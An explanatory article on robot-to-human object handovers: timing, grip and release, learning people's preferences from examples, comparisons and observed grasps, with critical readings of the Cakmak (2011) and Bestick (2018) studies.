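# Learning what people want from physical interaction in robot handover studies

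## What happens in a handover and what a robot can learn from it

In a handover, one agent, the giver, passes an object from its hand to the hand of another, the receiver. People do this many times a day with little thought, as when a nurse passes an instrument to a surgeon or someone at dinner passes the salt. Roboticists have worked on handovers since at least the 1990s, because a robot that helps in a home, hospital or workshop has to hand things to people. The robot is usually the giver and the person the receiver.

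A robot handing over an object has to decide where to hold it, which way round to present it, when to reach out, how firmly to keep its arm in place while the other person takes hold, and when to let go. Human givers hardly notice these decisions. Engineers can make all of them in advance. In their review of the field, *Object Handovers*, Ortenzi, Cosgun and colleagues (2020) found that most robots moved to a fixed or pre-planned location and that far fewer adjusted it to the person during the movement. The person then has to adjust to the robot, which the reviewers expect to become tiring over long use. Robots could instead learn these choices from people, but that requires evidence of what people want, which is harder to interpret than it seems.

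### A mug passed across a kitchen

Suppose a robot has to bring a mug of tea from the counter to someone at the kitchen table. It has to plan for the handover when it picks up the mug, because the person can only hold the part its gripper leaves free. If the gripper closes on the handle, the person has to take the mug by its hot side. The robot's grasp, arm posture and position at the moment of transfer make up the handover configuration, which determines the mug's location and orientation. *The Grasp Strategy of a Robot Passer Influences Performance and Quality* (Ortenzi, Cini and colleagues, 2020) names three features of this configuration that matter to the receiver: the object's location, its orientation, and the part left unobstructed.

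*A systematic review of handover actions in human dyads* (Kopnarski, Rudisch and Voelcker-Rehage, 2023) reports that human givers plan for the receiver by leaving a handle free when they can and adjusting their own grasp to what the receiver will do next. Researchers call the handle an affordance, a use that an object's shape allows. In one experiment in the review, with 17 everyday objects, givers held the object between thumb and fingertips in 73.6% of trials when passing it on, compared with 50.9% when acting alone. A fingertip grip covers less of the surface, leaving more for the receiver to hold.

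The giver then approaches the receiver. In *Toward Seamless Human–Robot Handovers*, Strabala, Lee and colleagues (2013) watched five pairs of strangers pass ten household objects in a room furnished as a kitchen, while the receiver read a magazine or packed a box. Givers carried the object in both hands 66% of the time, although nothing was heavy. The researchers interpret this as a sign that the giver is not yet offering the object. Close to the receiver, givers lowered one hand and reached out with the other. In 58% of trials, the giver came near and moved the object to the receiver's hand. In 34%, the giver reached out from further away and the receiver reached too. In 7%, the receiver held out a hand without looking and the giver put the object into it. In 30% of handovers with cups, pots, books and newspapers, givers turned the object to make it easier to take, for instance by turning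 a cup's handle toward the receiver.

The way a giver carries an object can also indicate its weight to the receiver. *Unveiling the invisible* (Kopnarski, Rudisch and colleagues, 2024) studied 20 pairs and found that receivers use cues to an object's weight when they plan their grip. A robot arm that moves a full mug exactly as it moves an empty one would give no such cue.

Then the two have to agree on a moment. In a second kitchen study, Strabala and colleagues recorded 27 pairs unpacking groceries and packing a picnic basket, and marked gaze, position and handovers ten times a second. From these recordings they built a decision tree, a chain of yes-or-no tests, that predicts when a giver is about to reach out. Four conditions mattered:

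- The hand has not received anything in the previous three seconds, and neither person has been passing things by way of the table.
- The giver holds an object and does not face away from the receiver.
- The giver turns to face the receiver, who is looking towards the giver.
- The giver looks at the object or at the receiver.

When all four held, a handover followed with a probability of 89%. The researchers stress this figure, but the tree predicted 82% of the reaches in recordings kept aside for testing, which is a better guide to how it would do on new handovers. People could start reaching when they were as much as 3.5 metres apart, so distance alone is a poor trigger for a robot. A robot also has more than one moment to choose. *Collaborative Object Handover in a Robot Crafting Assistant* (2025) describes a robot that adapts when the whole episode starts, when the transfer starts and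 when the transfer ends.

Once the receiver touches the mug, both parties hold it. Each squeezes it (the grip force) and carries part of its weight (the load force). The robot chooses its stiffness, which is how strongly its arm resists being moved off its planned path. A stiff arm keeps the tea level, but the receiver has to work against it. A soft arm gives way to the receiver's hand, but may also do so to a clumsy nudge.

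The last choice is the release rule, the condition under which the robot opens its gripper. The mug falls if the gripper opens too early, and the receiver has to tug at the mug if it opens too late. In most of the robots that Ortenzi and colleagues reviewed, the gripper opens completely as soon as a sensor registers a pull, which they describe as simplistic.

### Half a second, and two people in charge

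The giver and receiver have very little time for the joint hold and the release. *A Human-Inspired Controller for Fluid Human-Robot Handovers* (Medina, Duvallet and colleagues, 2016) reports that earlier studies put the transfer between two people at 300 to 500 milliseconds. *A Multimodal Data Set of Human Handovers* (Khanna, Björkman and Smith, 2023) measured it on a much larger scale, with 13 pairs who passed a sensor-filled baton across a table 8,672 times. The average was close to 500 milliseconds, but pairs ranged from about 400 to about 580 with the ordinary 0.8-kilogram baton. Adding a kilogram significantly lengthened the transfer in nine of the 13 pairs, and having the giver close their eyes did so in ten.

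The effect of closed eyes suggests how people let go so quickly. In *Humans adjust their grip force when passing an object*, Controzzi, Singh and colleagues (2018) had 14 givers hold out a small object while a trained experimenter took it at one of three speeds. Givers who could see began to loosen their grip about 5 milliseconds after contact on average. That is far too soon to be a reaction to touch, so they must have predicted the contact by watching the hand approach. Blindfolded givers took about 108 milliseconds. Like them, a robot with only a force sensor in its wrist can't see the hand coming and has to wait for contact.

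Receivers notice differences in release timing. In a second experiment, Controzzi and colleagues had 11 men take the object from a robotic hand with 12 release settings. At medium handover durations, the men rated a hand that started opening about 29 milliseconds after contact higher than one that started after 74 milliseconds. Hardly any of them found even the fastest release too early.

Givers and receivers have different jobs in a handover. Ortenzi and colleagues report that grip-force measurements in human pairs suggest the giver is responsible for the object's safety and the receiver for the timing of the transfer. Givers squeeze harder than they need to, and Medina and colleagues note that they keep some grip even when they no longer carry any weight. So a robot giver has to learn more than the receiver's preference for quick release. Controzzi's experiment did not involve an object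 as risky to hand over as hot tea.

*Grip-force modulation in human-to-human object handovers* (Döhring, Müller and Joch, 2020) describes handovers as difficult because two separate control systems must each account for the other while planning their own movements. It is uncertain how far findings about human pairs apply to robots, and the evidence is limited. The ten studies that Kopnarski and colleagues reviewed in 2023 had 189 participants in total, most of them young adults, and in five of the studies an experimenter played the receiver. One of the reviewed studies found hand paths so distinctive that the researchers could identify a participant from them, so a robot that copies the average giver may not suit any particular person.

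### Turning preferences into a rule

Many learning methods express what a person wants as a reward function, a rule that scores each possible behaviour; the robot then picks the behaviour with the highest score. A cost function is the same thing with the sign reversed, so that the robot looks for the lowest score. For the mug, a very simple cost function might be

cost = *a* × (centimetres the receiver must reach) + *b* × (degrees the receiver must turn the wrist)

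The engineer chooses the two quantities, and the robot learns the weights *a* and *b*. Suppose one handover offers the mug 50 centimetres away with the handle facing the receiver, and another offers it at 40 centimetres but requires a 30-degree turn of the wrist. If a person prefers the more distant mug, then 50*a* is less than 40*a* + 30*b*, so *a* is less than 3*b*. This person minds an extra centimetre of reach less than three degrees of wrist rotation. Further choices narrow the range, but people are not perfectly consistent, so the methods have to allow for some error in each answer.

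The rule can represent only the factors the engineer included. If the person chose the distant mug because the robot's arm came uncomfortably close to their face in the other handover, the robot will draw a false conclusion about wrists, and more data of the same kind will not reveal the mistake.

Some robots copy behaviour directly, without a reward function. For example, Khanna and colleagues used their recordings of human pairs to train a program to detect when a giver would start to let go, based on the forces on the object.

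### Where the evidence comes from

Evidence of a person's preferences can be explicit feedback, which is a judgement the person gives on purpose, or implicit feedback, which is behaviour that the robot treats as a sign of a preference even though the person may not have meant it as one.

People can supply examples by posing the robot in a way they consider good or by handing things to each other while sensors record them. An example can convey many choices at once, including some that the person could not put into words. But it does not show which choices mattered, and a pose that is natural for a human arm may be odd or impossible for a robot's.

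Comparisons are easier for the person, who experiences two handovers and says which was better. The answer carries little information because it doesn't show how much better that handover was, or why. People can also rate each handover with a number, but what a robot can learn from the ratings depends heavily on the question. Ortenzi and colleagues propose a standard set of eight statements for receivers to rate, on the fluency of the team, trust in the robot and shared goals. The set makes experiments easier to compare, but none of the statements covers whether the object came the right way round. A robot learning from these ratings would have to work out which of its actions led to them.

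A robot can learn from how a person takes an object without asking them for any extra effort. If most people reach for a mug's handle, that is some evidence that they want to hold it there. *Reactive Task-Oriented Robot-Human Handovers via Generative Hypothesis Selection* (2026) reports an experiment that compared the orientation in which a robot presented each tool with the grasp that people then used. The weakness of this evidence is that people can only choose from the grasps the robot leaves available. When the gripper covers the handle, people have to take the mug by its body, so their grasp doesn't show which part they would prefer to hold.

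Body signals include heart rate, skin conductance, pupil size, muscle activity and gaze direction. They can be recorded continuously without interrupting the task, but they are ambiguous. A raised heart rate, for example, may come from fear of the robot or from having just walked across the room. Ortenzi and colleagues left body signals out of their proposed minimum set of measures because they require sensors on the body and are difficult to standardise.

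Finally, a person can push the robot's arm to where they would rather have it. A push has a direction and a size, so it can give the robot more information than a rating. During a handover, though, the person will also pull on the object to take it, and the robot has to distinguish a correction from a pull or an accidental bump.

### Four things that are easy to confuse

An experimenter could record the outcome of a handover in several ways, and a robot would learn something different from each. Suppose the robot holds out the mug by its handle, and the receiver takes it by the body, winces, shifts it to the other hand and drinks. The experimenter could record that the transfer succeeded, that the receiver grasped the body of the mug (the only grasp available), that the handover was physically awkward, or what the receiver said when asked about it afterwards, which might be a complaint or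 a polite answer that it was fine.

The handovers people say they prefer are not always the physically easiest. Strabala and colleagues had a robot hand over objects in configurations learned from people's examples and in configurations planned to be easy to reach. Participants leaned towards the learned ones, although these made them step forward, bend or fully stretch the arm more often (36 times against 27). The preference was weak and the group small, but a robot trained only to minimise reaching would not have learned it.

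*R2HandoverSim* (Zhang, Dhafer and colleagues, 2026) tested four methods of choosing a grasp and a handover pose, first in a simulator and then on a real robot arm in 600 handovers with 30 people. In the simulator, a motionless model hand stood in for the receiver. A simulated handover counted as unsafe if the robot touched that hand, and as blocked if the robot's fingers covered the part of the object meant for the receiver. The participants rated each method from 1 to 5.

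| Method | Simulated success | Simulated unsafe contact | Simulated blocked grasp | Real success | Comfort | Felt safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intent-Handover | 67.9% | 6.3% | 3.8% | 73.3% | 3.8 | 3.7 |
| Contact-Handover | 66.2% | 3.6% | 4.2% | 56.7% | 2.5 | 2.4 |
| FC-Handover | 59.6% | 6.6% | 9.2% | 63.3% | 3.2 | 2.9 |
| Handover-VA | 51.9% | 10.2% | 6.2% | 60.0% | 2.8 | 2.8 |

(Blocked grasps refer only to objects with a definite part for the receiver to hold, such as screwdrivers.)

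Avoiding collisions is evidently not enough to make people feel safe. Contact-Handover had the fewest unsafe contacts in simulation, but people rated it the least safe. On the real robot, sensor errors led it to grasp objects partly over the area the receiver needed, and objects sometimes slipped.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that blocked grasps in simulation predict people's opinions better than simulated success does. Their figures support this only for the best method. FC-Handover had the most blocked grasps but came second in comfort and in how safe people felt, while Contact-Handover had nearly the fewest and came last in both. The four methods rank in the same order by success on the real robot as they do by comfort and felt safety. With only four methods this may be luck, but it suggests that real success matched people's opinions fairly closely, and that the larger gap was between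 success in simulation and success on the real robot.

Even success with real people can overstate a robot's skill. Three of the four methods did better with people than in simulation, and Zhang and colleagues attribute this partly to the receivers, who turned their wrists and changed their angle of approach to suit whatever the robot presented. The handover counts as a success for the robot even though the person did the extra work. A robot that learned only from success would have no reason to reduce that work, and one that treated the turned wrist as a preference would keep presenting objects in ways that require it.

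What a study can show also depends on when the experimenter stops watching. People generally take an object in order to use it, so a handover is worse if the receiver has to turn a hammer round before striking. Ortenzi and colleagues found that very few experiments gave the receiver a task after the handover, and *Collaborative Object Handover in a Robot Crafting Assistant* still describes tasks before and after the handover as rarely considered. In the 2026 experiment on tool orientation, the 12 participants had to drink from the mug, scoop with the ladle or drive the screw immediately after taking the object, so the researchers could see whether it had arrived ready for use.

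## Learning where to hold the object from examples set up on a screen

A person who knows how they want a mug held out can show the robot by posing it. In *Human Preferences for Robot-Human Hand-over Configurations*, Cakmak, Srinivasa and colleagues (2011) let people do this on a computer screen, turned their examples into a rule for choosing handover configurations, and tried the rule on a real robot. In this experiment, mentioned above, people tended to prefer learned configurations that made them stretch more, but the results for each object support that finding less strongly than the totals do.

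### Posing a robot with sliders

Ten people aged 19 to 36 took part in the first stage. They stood in front of HERB, a two-armed home robot, to get a sense of its size, and looked at the five objects: a bottle, a mug, a notebook, a plate and a shaker. Then they used eight sliders to pose a simulated HERB. Six set the object's position and rotation, one set the robot's distance from the receiver, and one chose among 10 to 20 ways of gripping the object. An extra slider let them change the arm posture when more than one was possible. The steps were coarse, at 10 centimetres and 45 degrees. Each person saved four configurations they considered good and four they considered bad for each object, giving 40 good and 40 bad examples per object.

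The good configurations clustered around a few similar values, so these ten people largely agreed. The researchers checked whether a simulated person could take the object in each example without moving from the spot. They also checked whether the object was in its usual orientation, the one in which people most often see it. For the bottle, plate and shaker, this was any upright pose. The mug had to be upright with its handle on the right, and the notebook had to lie flat and readable.

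| Object | Good examples within reach | Bad examples within reach | Good examples in usual orientation | Bad examples in usual orientation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottle | 83% | 63% | 65% | 40% |
| Plate | 93% | 50% | 85% | 20% |
| Mug | 63% | 30% | 36% | 10% |
| Shaker | 40% | 28% | 68% | 28% |
| Notebook | 53% | 18% | 50% | 40% |

People clearly considered reach, since their bad examples were harder to reach than their good ones. But the simulated person could not take the shaker at all in most of the configurations that people called good, and could take the notebook in only about half. The positions were mostly sensible, and the rotations were more of a problem. This is plausible for a task on a screen, where people can see that an object is too far away but can't feel whether their wrist would turn far enough to take it.

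The same ten people then chose one picture from each of 61 pairs. In most pairs, the two configurations differed in one respect, such as height or grip. When only one picture showed the object in its usual orientation, people chose it 84% of the time. Cakmak and colleagues suggest the usual orientation as a safe choice for objects a robot has not handed over before. It is less clear why people prefer it. An upright bottle is also stable, and a mug with its handle on the right suits the right-handed receiver that participants had been told to imagine. The best orientation may also depend on what the receiver does next.

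People also preferred the object higher (86%), nearer (74%) and further to the left (90%). The sliders covered only a region in front of the right hand, so moving the object left brought it towards the middle of the receiver's view, which may explain this preference in right-handed receivers.

The remaining preferences concerned the robot's arm. People chose an extended arm over a bent one in 92% of choices, and a posture that a human arm could copy in 76%. The researchers defined these properties to capture preferences they had seen in the data, so the two figures are less of a discovery than they seem. For three of the picture comparisons, including the one on usual orientation, the published chi-squared values are larger than the number of choices, which is impossible in a test against an even split. The percentages are therefore the better guide.

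### A score built from good and bad examples

To choose a configuration for the real robot, Cakmak and colleagues gave every candidate a score:

score = (average similarity to the good examples) ÷ (average similarity to the bad examples)

Similarity runs from 0 to 1 and is the average of three scores. Two of them rise as the object's pose and the robot's distance from the receiver get closer to those in the example. The third is 1 if the grip is identical to the example's and 0 otherwise, so a grip shifted by a centimetre scores 0.

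Suppose one way of holding out the mug has an average similarity of 0.8 to the good examples and 0.5 to the bad ones, so its score is 0.8 divided by 0.5, or 1.6. Another has similarities of 0.7 and 0.35, which give a score of 2.0. The robot picks the second because it is much less similar to the bad examples, even though it is also slightly less similar to the good ones. The choice therefore depends heavily on the bad examples, and these depend on which mistakes people thought of making. If everyone made their bad examples for a plate by tipping it over, the robot would learn to keep plates level but would learn little about how far away to hold them.

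The score also falls gradually with distance from the good examples, whereas a person's reach has a sharp limit. Nothing in the formula represents the receiver's arm, so moving the mug 10 centimetres farther from those examples lowers the score by about the same amount whether the receiver can still take it comfortably or now has to step forward.

Strabala and colleagues, whose team overlapped with the original one, later described the method differently. They wrote that people gave five good and five bad examples, and that the robot used the median of the good values for each slider. The two rules would often give similar answers, because the median of a set of numbers has the smallest average distance to them. But the median rule doesn't use the bad examples, and it is not clear which account is right.

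### A planner that counts ways to take the object

The rival method used a simulated person with jointed arms and hands instead of examples. It looked for the object pose with the largest feasible set, which is the set of all the ways a receiver could take the object given how the robot holds it out. The planner then chose the grip and robot position that left the robot the most possible arm postures, and from those it picked the posture furthest from the joint limits.

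Counting the ways a person could take the mug is a crude measure of ease because, as the researchers acknowledge, it ignores how good each way is. A pose that allows thirty awkward ways scores higher than one that allows twenty comfortable ones. The researchers also simplified the count to depend only on the object's pose, before the planner had decided where the robot's fingers would go.

### Ten other people and a real robot

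Ten new participants, all right-handed, took each object from HERB twice, once in the learned configuration and once in the planned one, in random order. HERB turned to face the participant, drove up, asked them to take the object and opened its gripper when it sensed a pull. The participant then put the object on a tray behind them. After each pair of handovers, they answered four questions about which was better.

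| Question | Learned | Planned | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which one did you prefer? | 62% | 38% | .09 |
| Which one looked more natural? | 64% | 36% | .05 |
| Which one was easier to take? | 54% | 46% | .57 |
| Which one was more appropriate? | 62% | 38% | .09 |

The p-value is the probability of a split at least this uneven if people had no real preference. Only the result for naturalness reaches the usual threshold of .05, and even that overstates the evidence, because the calculation treats the 50 answers to each question as independent when ten people gave five each. Someone who dislikes oddly bent robot arms will probably dislike them with every object. If this made the 50 answers equivalent to only 25 independent ones, the p-value would rise to about .16 for naturalness and about .23 for liking. The correct adjustment is unknown, but the evidence for a general preference is weak.

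In the videos, the researchers counted 36 events of bending, stepping forward or full stretching with the learned configurations and 28 with the planned ones. (Strabala and colleagues give the figure of 27 mentioned earlier, but the original counts for each object add up to 28.) Together with the answers, these counts seem to show a conflict between what people like and what is easy for them, though the results for individual objects are more mixed.

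| Object | People who preferred learned (of 10) | People who found learned easier (of 10) | Events with learned | Events with planned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottle | 7 | 5 | 6 | 2 |
| Mug | 8 | 7 | 1 | 5 |
| Notebook | 4 | 4 | 7 | 2 |
| Plate | 6 | 5 | 3 | 6 |
| Shaker | 6 | 6 | 19 | 13 |

With the mug, the learned configuration was both better liked and easier on the body. The planner had turned the mug upside down with its handle towards the receiver, because the simulated hand could hold it comfortably that way. Some people twisted their hand as they took the mug to turn it upright. Six participants said the learned configuration had the handle in the right place. The planner accounted for comfort but not for what a mug is used for, so its pose would not have worked with a drink in the mug.

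For the notebook, by contrast, six of the ten people preferred the planned configuration. One said she did not have to stretch her hand out as much, and another said it suited the way she naturally turned her hand when reaching for a notebook. Even so, six of the ten thought the learned configuration looked more natural, which suggests that, at least with this object, people distinguished between a handover that looked natural and one they wanted.

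For the mug, the notebook and the plate, the majority preferred whichever configuration caused less bending, stepping and stretching. The apparent conflict comes from the bottle and the shaker. The shaker accounts for half of all the events and for six of the eight events that separate the two methods, yet some participants said its two configurations were almost the same. The bottle was the only object for which a clear majority chose the handover that took more effort, and the difference was four events.

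The simulated person was also too short, at 162 centimetres, while the participants averaged 175.5. One participant, who was 192 centimetres tall, had to bend for every handover, which would account for ten of the experiment's 32 bends. For this reason, the researchers warn against reading much into the absolute counts. The mismatch probably hurt the planner's results most, since it had computed its poses for a shorter person. A planner given each person's height might have saved people more effort, and they might have liked its handovers better.

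### Naturalness against reach

One explanation for the results is that people care about more than reach, and will take a small step to get a level plate and an arm that does not look contorted. Participants' comments support this, as they called the arm in some planned handovers awkward, and one objected to the slant of the plate. If this is right, the remedy is to add terms to the planner's cost function. Cakmak and colleagues recommend that planners keep the object visible and in its usual orientation, take account of handles, and extend the robot's arm.

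A newer comparison of four handover methods by Zhang and colleagues supports this. Participants rated the naturalness of Intent-Handover at 4.1 out of 5 on average and FC-Handover at 3.4, although FC-Handover had failed least often in simulation to bring the object near the hand (3.3% of trials, against 4.4% for Intent-Handover). Handover-VA scored lowest, at 2.5, which the researchers attribute to a fixed orientation rule that often made people turn their wrists. Unnatural handovers were therefore often physically awkward too, so naturalness and ease don't necessarily conflict.

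The other explanation is that people judging pictures miss what they would have felt when taking the object. Those who set the sliders never took an object in the poses they chose, and they approved many poses that the simulated person could not reach. People comparing the picture pairs saw the scene from outside, not from where the receiver would stand. This explanation accounts well for the notebook result, since people who had to take the notebook preferred the planner's choice.

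It does less to explain why people liked the learned bottle pose, because they gave that opinion after taking the bottle from a real robot. Their answers may still have given extra weight to how the handover looked, because the experimenter had told them to pay attention to the object's position and orientation and to the robot's arm, and had read them the four questions beforehand. They also took each object only once per method. Stepping forward once is little trouble, but it might matter more to someone who takes parts from a robot all day.

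Both explanations are probably partly right. The preference for an upright mug persisted with a real robot, but the preference for the notebook pose did not. A direct test would have the same people pose the robot on a screen, take the objects in those poses, and then adjust the sliders again. If they moved the objects closer, they had misjudged the distance on the screen. If they kept a pose that made them stretch, they wanted something other than easy reach.

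Pictures can help show which poses people recognise as a handover. In an online survey that Strabala and colleagues summarise, 50 people looked at 15 images of a robot holding a bottle and said what it was doing. The image most often taken for a handover (by 92% of people) showed an extended arm and a bottle tilted towards the viewer. But the people who set the sliders mostly kept the bottle upright, so even on a screen, the pose that best signals a handover may not be the one people want.

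### Judgements on a screen and in the room

A few studies have compared the two kinds of judgement directly, though none has repeated Cakmak's experiment in both forms. Woods, Walters and colleagues (2006), in *Comparing Human Robot Interaction Scenarios Using Live and Video Based Methods*, had 15 people both watch a robot on video bring a television remote control to a seated actor and sit in the chair themselves while it approached. Of the 14 whose favourite direction of approach was known for both versions, eight gave the same answer each time. About six matches would have occurred by chance, given how popular each direction was. Agreement on the least liked direction was 85%, mainly because nearly everyone disliked a robot coming straight at them.

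At least in this small sample, video thus showed the group's preferences correctly but was a poor guide to any individual's, which matters for a robot trying to learn what one particular person wants. Woods and colleagues also expected video to work less well the more the person and the robot interact, and a handover involves more interaction than an approach.

*Human Preferences for Robot Eye Gaze in Human-to-Robot Handovers* (Faibish, Kshirsagar and colleagues, 2021) studied actual handovers, but with the robot as receiver. 72 people watched videos and another 72 handed objects to the robot, and both groups compared three patterns of robot gaze. Both groups liked it best when the robot looked at the giver's face, then the hand, then the face again, and least when it looked only at the hand. The researchers found no significant difference between the groups, but they also could not show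 that the groups' preferences were within ten percentage points of each other. In an earlier experiment by members of the same team, people who watched had preferred a glance from face to hand, while people who did the handover liked a steady look at the face almost as much. Gaze is also easy to study with video, because people can see it without reaching for anything.

Studies of other shared tasks disagree on whether people respond the same way in virtual and real settings. In *Comparing the Consistency of User Studies Conducted in Simulations and Laboratory Settings*, Hümmer, Riedelbauch and Henrich (2024) had 29 people assemble parts alongside a robot, some in a browser and some in a laboratory, and reported that decisions and impressions were consistent across the two. But dragging a part with a mouse was faster than lifting a real one, so they added a traffic light that made people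 wait, correcting for the kind of physical work that a handover study needs to measure. In *Examining the Difference in Human Behavior Between Virtual and Real-World Human-Robot Teaming*, Dallas, Getachew and colleagues (2026) found a significant difference in workload between virtual and real versions of a task, along with differences in people's strategies and in the kind of trust they placed in the robots.

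Researchers have continued to collect handover preferences on screens, partly to reach people who seldom come to a laboratory. In *Affordance-Aware Handovers with Human Arm Mobility Constraints*, Ardón, Cabrera and colleagues (2020) had 259 people watch clips of three handover methods and rate their safety, comfort and appropriateness. Of these people, 71 reported some limitation in moving their arms. One method held the object 75 centimetres from the person, another at 50 centimetres, and the researchers' own method brought it close to the person's hand. In a simulated human arm, the three methods required average efforts of 39, 20 and 12 newton-metres respectively (a measure of the turning force at the joints).

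People with limited arm movement favoured the researchers' method more than others did, so viewers evidently draw on some knowledge of their own bodies when judging a video, not only on how the handover looks. However, the 75-centimetre method also gripped the object without regard to its use, so the ratings can't distinguish a dislike of reaching from a dislike of the grip. The survey also didn't check whether the same people would give the same ratings with the object in front of them.

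Asking people first and then testing the answers on a robot is still the sounder approach. Biagi, Onfiani and colleagues (2026) did this in *Adaptive vs. Static Robot-to-Human Handover*. They asked people which way round they wanted a mug and a smartphone for a given task, then had 14 participants take the objects from a real robot arm. Participants reported less mental workload with the adaptive version than with a fixed pose. But the adaptive version also followed the person's hand, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the benefit came from the requested orientations.

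## Inferring a comfortable arm posture from how people take the object

A robot could hand over real objects and watch how people take them, instead of relying on judgements made at a screen. Bestick, Pandya and colleagues (2018) turned this idea into a learning method in *Learning Human Ergonomic Preferences for Handovers*. In earlier work, they had given the robot a cost function that seemed reasonable, but they worried that it might be wrong even for the average person, and that few people are average. In the 2018 method, the robot estimates a separate cost function for each person. Each way of holding out the object leaves the person a particular set of ways to take it, and the robot learns from the grasp they pick.

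### From a grasp to a belief about comfort

The method describes an arm posture by the angles of its joints. It assumes that each person has a neutral posture, which is their most comfortable one, and that discomfort grows as the joints move away from it:

cost of a posture = sum, over all joints, of weight × (joint angle − neutral angle)²

Because the cost function squares each joint's distance from neutral, doubling that distance quadruples the joint's contribution. Each weight represents how much the person minds moving that joint, so someone with a sore shoulder would have a high weight for the shoulder. The function has a neutral angle and a weight for each joint, which makes 14 numbers for an arm with seven joints.

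This simple model of comfort treats raising the arm 30 degrees above neutral as no worse than lowering it 30 degrees below, and twisting the forearm as equally uncomfortable whether the elbow is straight or bent. Bestick and colleagues chose it to keep the number of unknowns small, but their method would also work with other cost functions.

To interpret a grasp, the robot needs the feasible set as well. A program lists the places where the person could hold the object and calculates every arm posture that would bring their hand to each of them. People do not always choose the most comfortable of these postures, so the method assumes only that cheaper postures are more likely:

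probability of a posture = e^(−its cost) ÷ sum of e^(−cost) over the whole feasible set

Here e is about 2.72, so a person is about 2.72 times as likely to choose a posture as one whose cost is 1 higher. Dividing by the sum makes the probabilities add up to 1. It also makes each probability depend on the other available postures, so a choice is evidence only about how the chosen posture compares with them.

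After each handover, the robot revises its belief with Bayes' rule:

new belief in a cost function ∝ old belief × probability of the observed choice under that cost function

Here ∝ means "proportional to", and the robot rescales the results to add up to 1. In practice, the robot keeps a collection of candidate cost functions and gives more weight to those that made the observed choice likely.

### How much one grasp reveals

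In a hypothetical example, an arm has a single joint with a weight of 1 and a neutral angle of either 0 or 1 radian (about 57 degrees). The robot initially assigns the two angles equal probability. The person then takes the object with the joint at 0.2 radians.

Suppose a person took the object at 0.2 radians but could also have taken it at 0.9. If their neutral angle is 0, the squared differences from neutral are 0.04 and 0.81, and they would choose 0.2 with a probability of 68%. If their neutral angle is 1, the squared differences are 0.64 and 0.01, and the probability is only 35%. The probability the robot assigns to a neutral angle of 0 therefore rises from 50% to 68 ÷ (68 + 35), or about 66%.

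| Alternative to 0.2 radians | Chance of choosing 0.2 if neutral is 0 | Chance of choosing 0.2 if neutral is 1 | Belief in 0 afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 radians | 68% | 35% | 66% |
| 0.25 radians | 51% | 48% | 51% |
| None | 100% | 100% | 50% |

The person does the same thing in all three cases. When the alternative is 0.25 radians, the two postures feel much alike to anyone, so the robot learns almost nothing from the choice. With no alternative, everyone would have done the same, and the robot learns nothing. The calculation shows the same effect as the example of the mug with the covered handle.

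The weights also set how consistent the robot takes people to be. If the weight here were 10 instead of 1, choosing 0.2 over 0.9 would raise the belief in 0 to 99.8%, because a person who minds every movement that much would hardly ever pick the worse posture. Bestick and colleagues begin with a formula that has a separate number for consistency, but their robot uses a version without it, so the robot can't tell someone who chooses carelessly from someone who doesn't much mind how they move.

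### Comfortable questions and informative ones

Because the alternatives matter so much, how the robot holds out the object affects how fast it learns. Bestick and colleagues compared two strategies. A passive robot presents the object in the way it currently expects to be most comfortable for the person, and learns from the response as a by-product. An active robot presents it in the way it expects to most reduce its own uncertainty.

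In the one-joint example, suppose the robot can make a narrow offer, which the person can take at 0.4 or 0.6 radians, or a wide offer, which they can take at −0.8 or 1.8. The better posture has a cost of 0.16 in the narrow offer and 0.64 in the wide one, whichever neutral angle is right, so a passive robot makes the narrow offer. The person's choice then raises the robot's belief in one of the angles from 50% to 55%, whereas a choice from the wide offer would raise it to 93%. A passive robot would need 13 choices in a row favoring the same angle to become as confident as an active robot is after one. The active robot learns faster by making the wide offer, but the receiver has to reach more awkwardly.

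An ideal robot would weigh learning against comfort over the whole series of handovers, but Bestick and colleagues judged this calculation too demanding. They tested the two simpler strategies and a robot that made offers at random on simulated people. In one simulation, the person had a two-joint arm that moved in a plane, and the robot could choose from eight offers and ask up to five questions. Over 50 runs, it tried to find either the person's neutral posture or their joint weights. The researchers then checked its predictions on 300 new objects.

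The active robot learned fastest by every measure of accuracy. The passive robot found the neutral posture more slowly and never came close to the right joint weights. But the active robot also caused more discomfort, especially once the passive robot's estimate was good enough for it to make comfortable offers.

A second simulation used a realistic arm with seven joints, a set of bicycle handlebars and a U-shaped bicycle lock, with up to ten questions. The active robot again learned faster. When the passive robot tried to learn joint weights, it predicted new choices worse than before it had asked any questions, probably because its offers usually included a posture close to its best guess at neutral. If people take that posture, the robot seldom learns which joint they would rather move when they have to move one.

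Offers were most informative when the possible arm postures fell into widely separated groups. Handlebars have two grips far apart, so the arm's position depends heavily on which one the person takes, whereas the places to hold a lock are close together. The simulated people had cost functions of exactly the kind the robot assumed, so these simulations can show only how well the strategies work if the model is right.

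### Five people, handlebars and a lock

Bestick and colleagues then had five people aged 20 to 28 take the handlebars and the lock from a real robot. Rubber grips limited people to two places to hold each object. Each participant did five handovers with the active robot, then five with the passive robot, then 16 test handovers, eight with each object. During training, the robot could choose among four poses of each object. The active robot chose the handlebars every time, and the passive robot always chose the lock.

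For the first two rounds of training, the active robot's cost functions predicted the test choices better. After that, the two did about equally well. The researchers measured this by the probability each cost function assigned to people's choices, so the results do not show how often the robot would have guessed the right grip.

The active robot inferred four different neutral postures for the five participants, while the passive robot inferred only two because many people had answered its questions identically. The active questions may have revealed real differences between people, but picking grips on a whim would also have produced different postures. The researchers did not repeat the training to check whether each person would get the same result.

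The participants also gave their opinions of the two strategies, which the researchers called programs:

| Statement | Active | Passive |
|---|---|---|
| I prefer this program (average rating) | 3.4 | 4.4 |
| The robot was helpful (average rating) | 4.6 | 4.6 |
| The task was physically easy (average rating) | 4.8 | 4.8 |
| The way it handed me objects made the task easier (average rating) | 4.8 | 4.6 |
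| Choice when they had to pick one | 20% | 80% |

Bestick and colleagues write that users preferred the comfort of the passive robot, but the ratings give little support for comfort as the reason. People found the task equally easy with both robots and rated the active one slightly higher for making it easier. The 80% who preferred the passive robot were also only four people out of five. If nobody had a real preference, a split at least this uneven in either direction would occur 38% of the time.

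Even a real preference could have other causes. The passive robot always came second, when participants had become more used to taking things from the robot. It also handed over a different object, and participants may have preferred taking a lock to taking handlebars. The researchers could have dealt with the order problem by reversing the order for some participants. The difference in objects is harder to avoid, because the strategies themselves led to it. A fair comparison would give both robots the same object and let them choose only how to hold it.

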